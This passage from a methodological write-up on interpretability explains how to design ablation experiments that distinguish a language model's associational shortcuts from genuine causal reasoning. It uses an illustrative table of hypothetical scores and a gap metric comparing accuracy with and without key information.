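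Held-out items should include new causal structures, not only new stories. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), for example, fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about 250 causal models and tests it on 20 others. In an ablation study, the tester could choose heads using stories with a confounder, then test them on stories where the treatment works through an intermediate step. If the ablation had an effect only on the confounder stories, the heads might serve one template rather than causal reasoning in general.

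The associational questions must be easy enough for the model under test to avoid a floor effect. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, was close to guessing on CLadder's correlation questions. In the tutor story, the associational question only requires comparing two percentages.

### Comparing scores before and after an ablation

The next table applies this design to a model that answers interventional questions by association. The scores are imaginary.

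| Result | Interventional, agreement items | Interventional, conflict items | Associational, conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ablation | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Shortcut removed, no capability released | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Capability released | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Causal answers to both kinds of question | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| General damage | 50% | 50% | 50% |

As in the test with 100 scenarios, removing the shortcut raises the score on conflict items even if nothing replaces it, but then the score on agreement items falls by the same amount. Releasing a suppressed capability raises the conflict score without lowering the agreement score, and leaves the associational score at 95%.

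A model that starts at 95% in all three columns can also lose the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. If it gives the same answer to both questions on a conflict item, it gets exactly one right, so the sum of its two scores on conflict items falls from 190% to 100%. If the interventional score falls to 5%, the model is answering both questions by association. If the associational score falls to 5% instead, it is giving the causal answer to both. If both scores fall to 50%, the model may be guessing or giving a constant answer.

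Testers who have to use an existing benchmark with shortcuts in it can measure how much the needed information helps,

$$G = F - R ,$$

where $F$ is accuracy on the full questions and $R$ is accuracy with that information removed. Suppose $F$ is 80% and $R$ is 75% before an ablation, so that $G$ is 5 points. After the ablation, scores of 55% and 50% would leave $G$ unchanged, which suggests that the ablation removed a shortcut and released nothing. Scores of 78% and 50% would raise $G$ to 28 points. The model would then depend much more on the information, which is what we would expect from a release, even though its accuracy on the full questions had fallen slightly. Scores of 75% and 75% would reduce $G$ to zero, so the model would no longer benefit from the information at all.

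A rise in $G$ alone doesn't prove causal reasoning, because a shortcut may also depend on the removed text. For instance, deleting CLadder's probabilities also stops a model from using the shortcut of comparing the first two. $G$ is most useful when measured by removing only text that a shortcut doesn't need, such as the description of what affects what.

We know of no study that runs this full comparison before and after an ablation on a model trained on ordinary text, though one may exist. Clarke and colleagues removed information from English questions but did not ablate the models' components. Butkus and Kriegeskorte edited a transformer's activations and checked its answers against a known causal model, but the transformer had not been trained on English.
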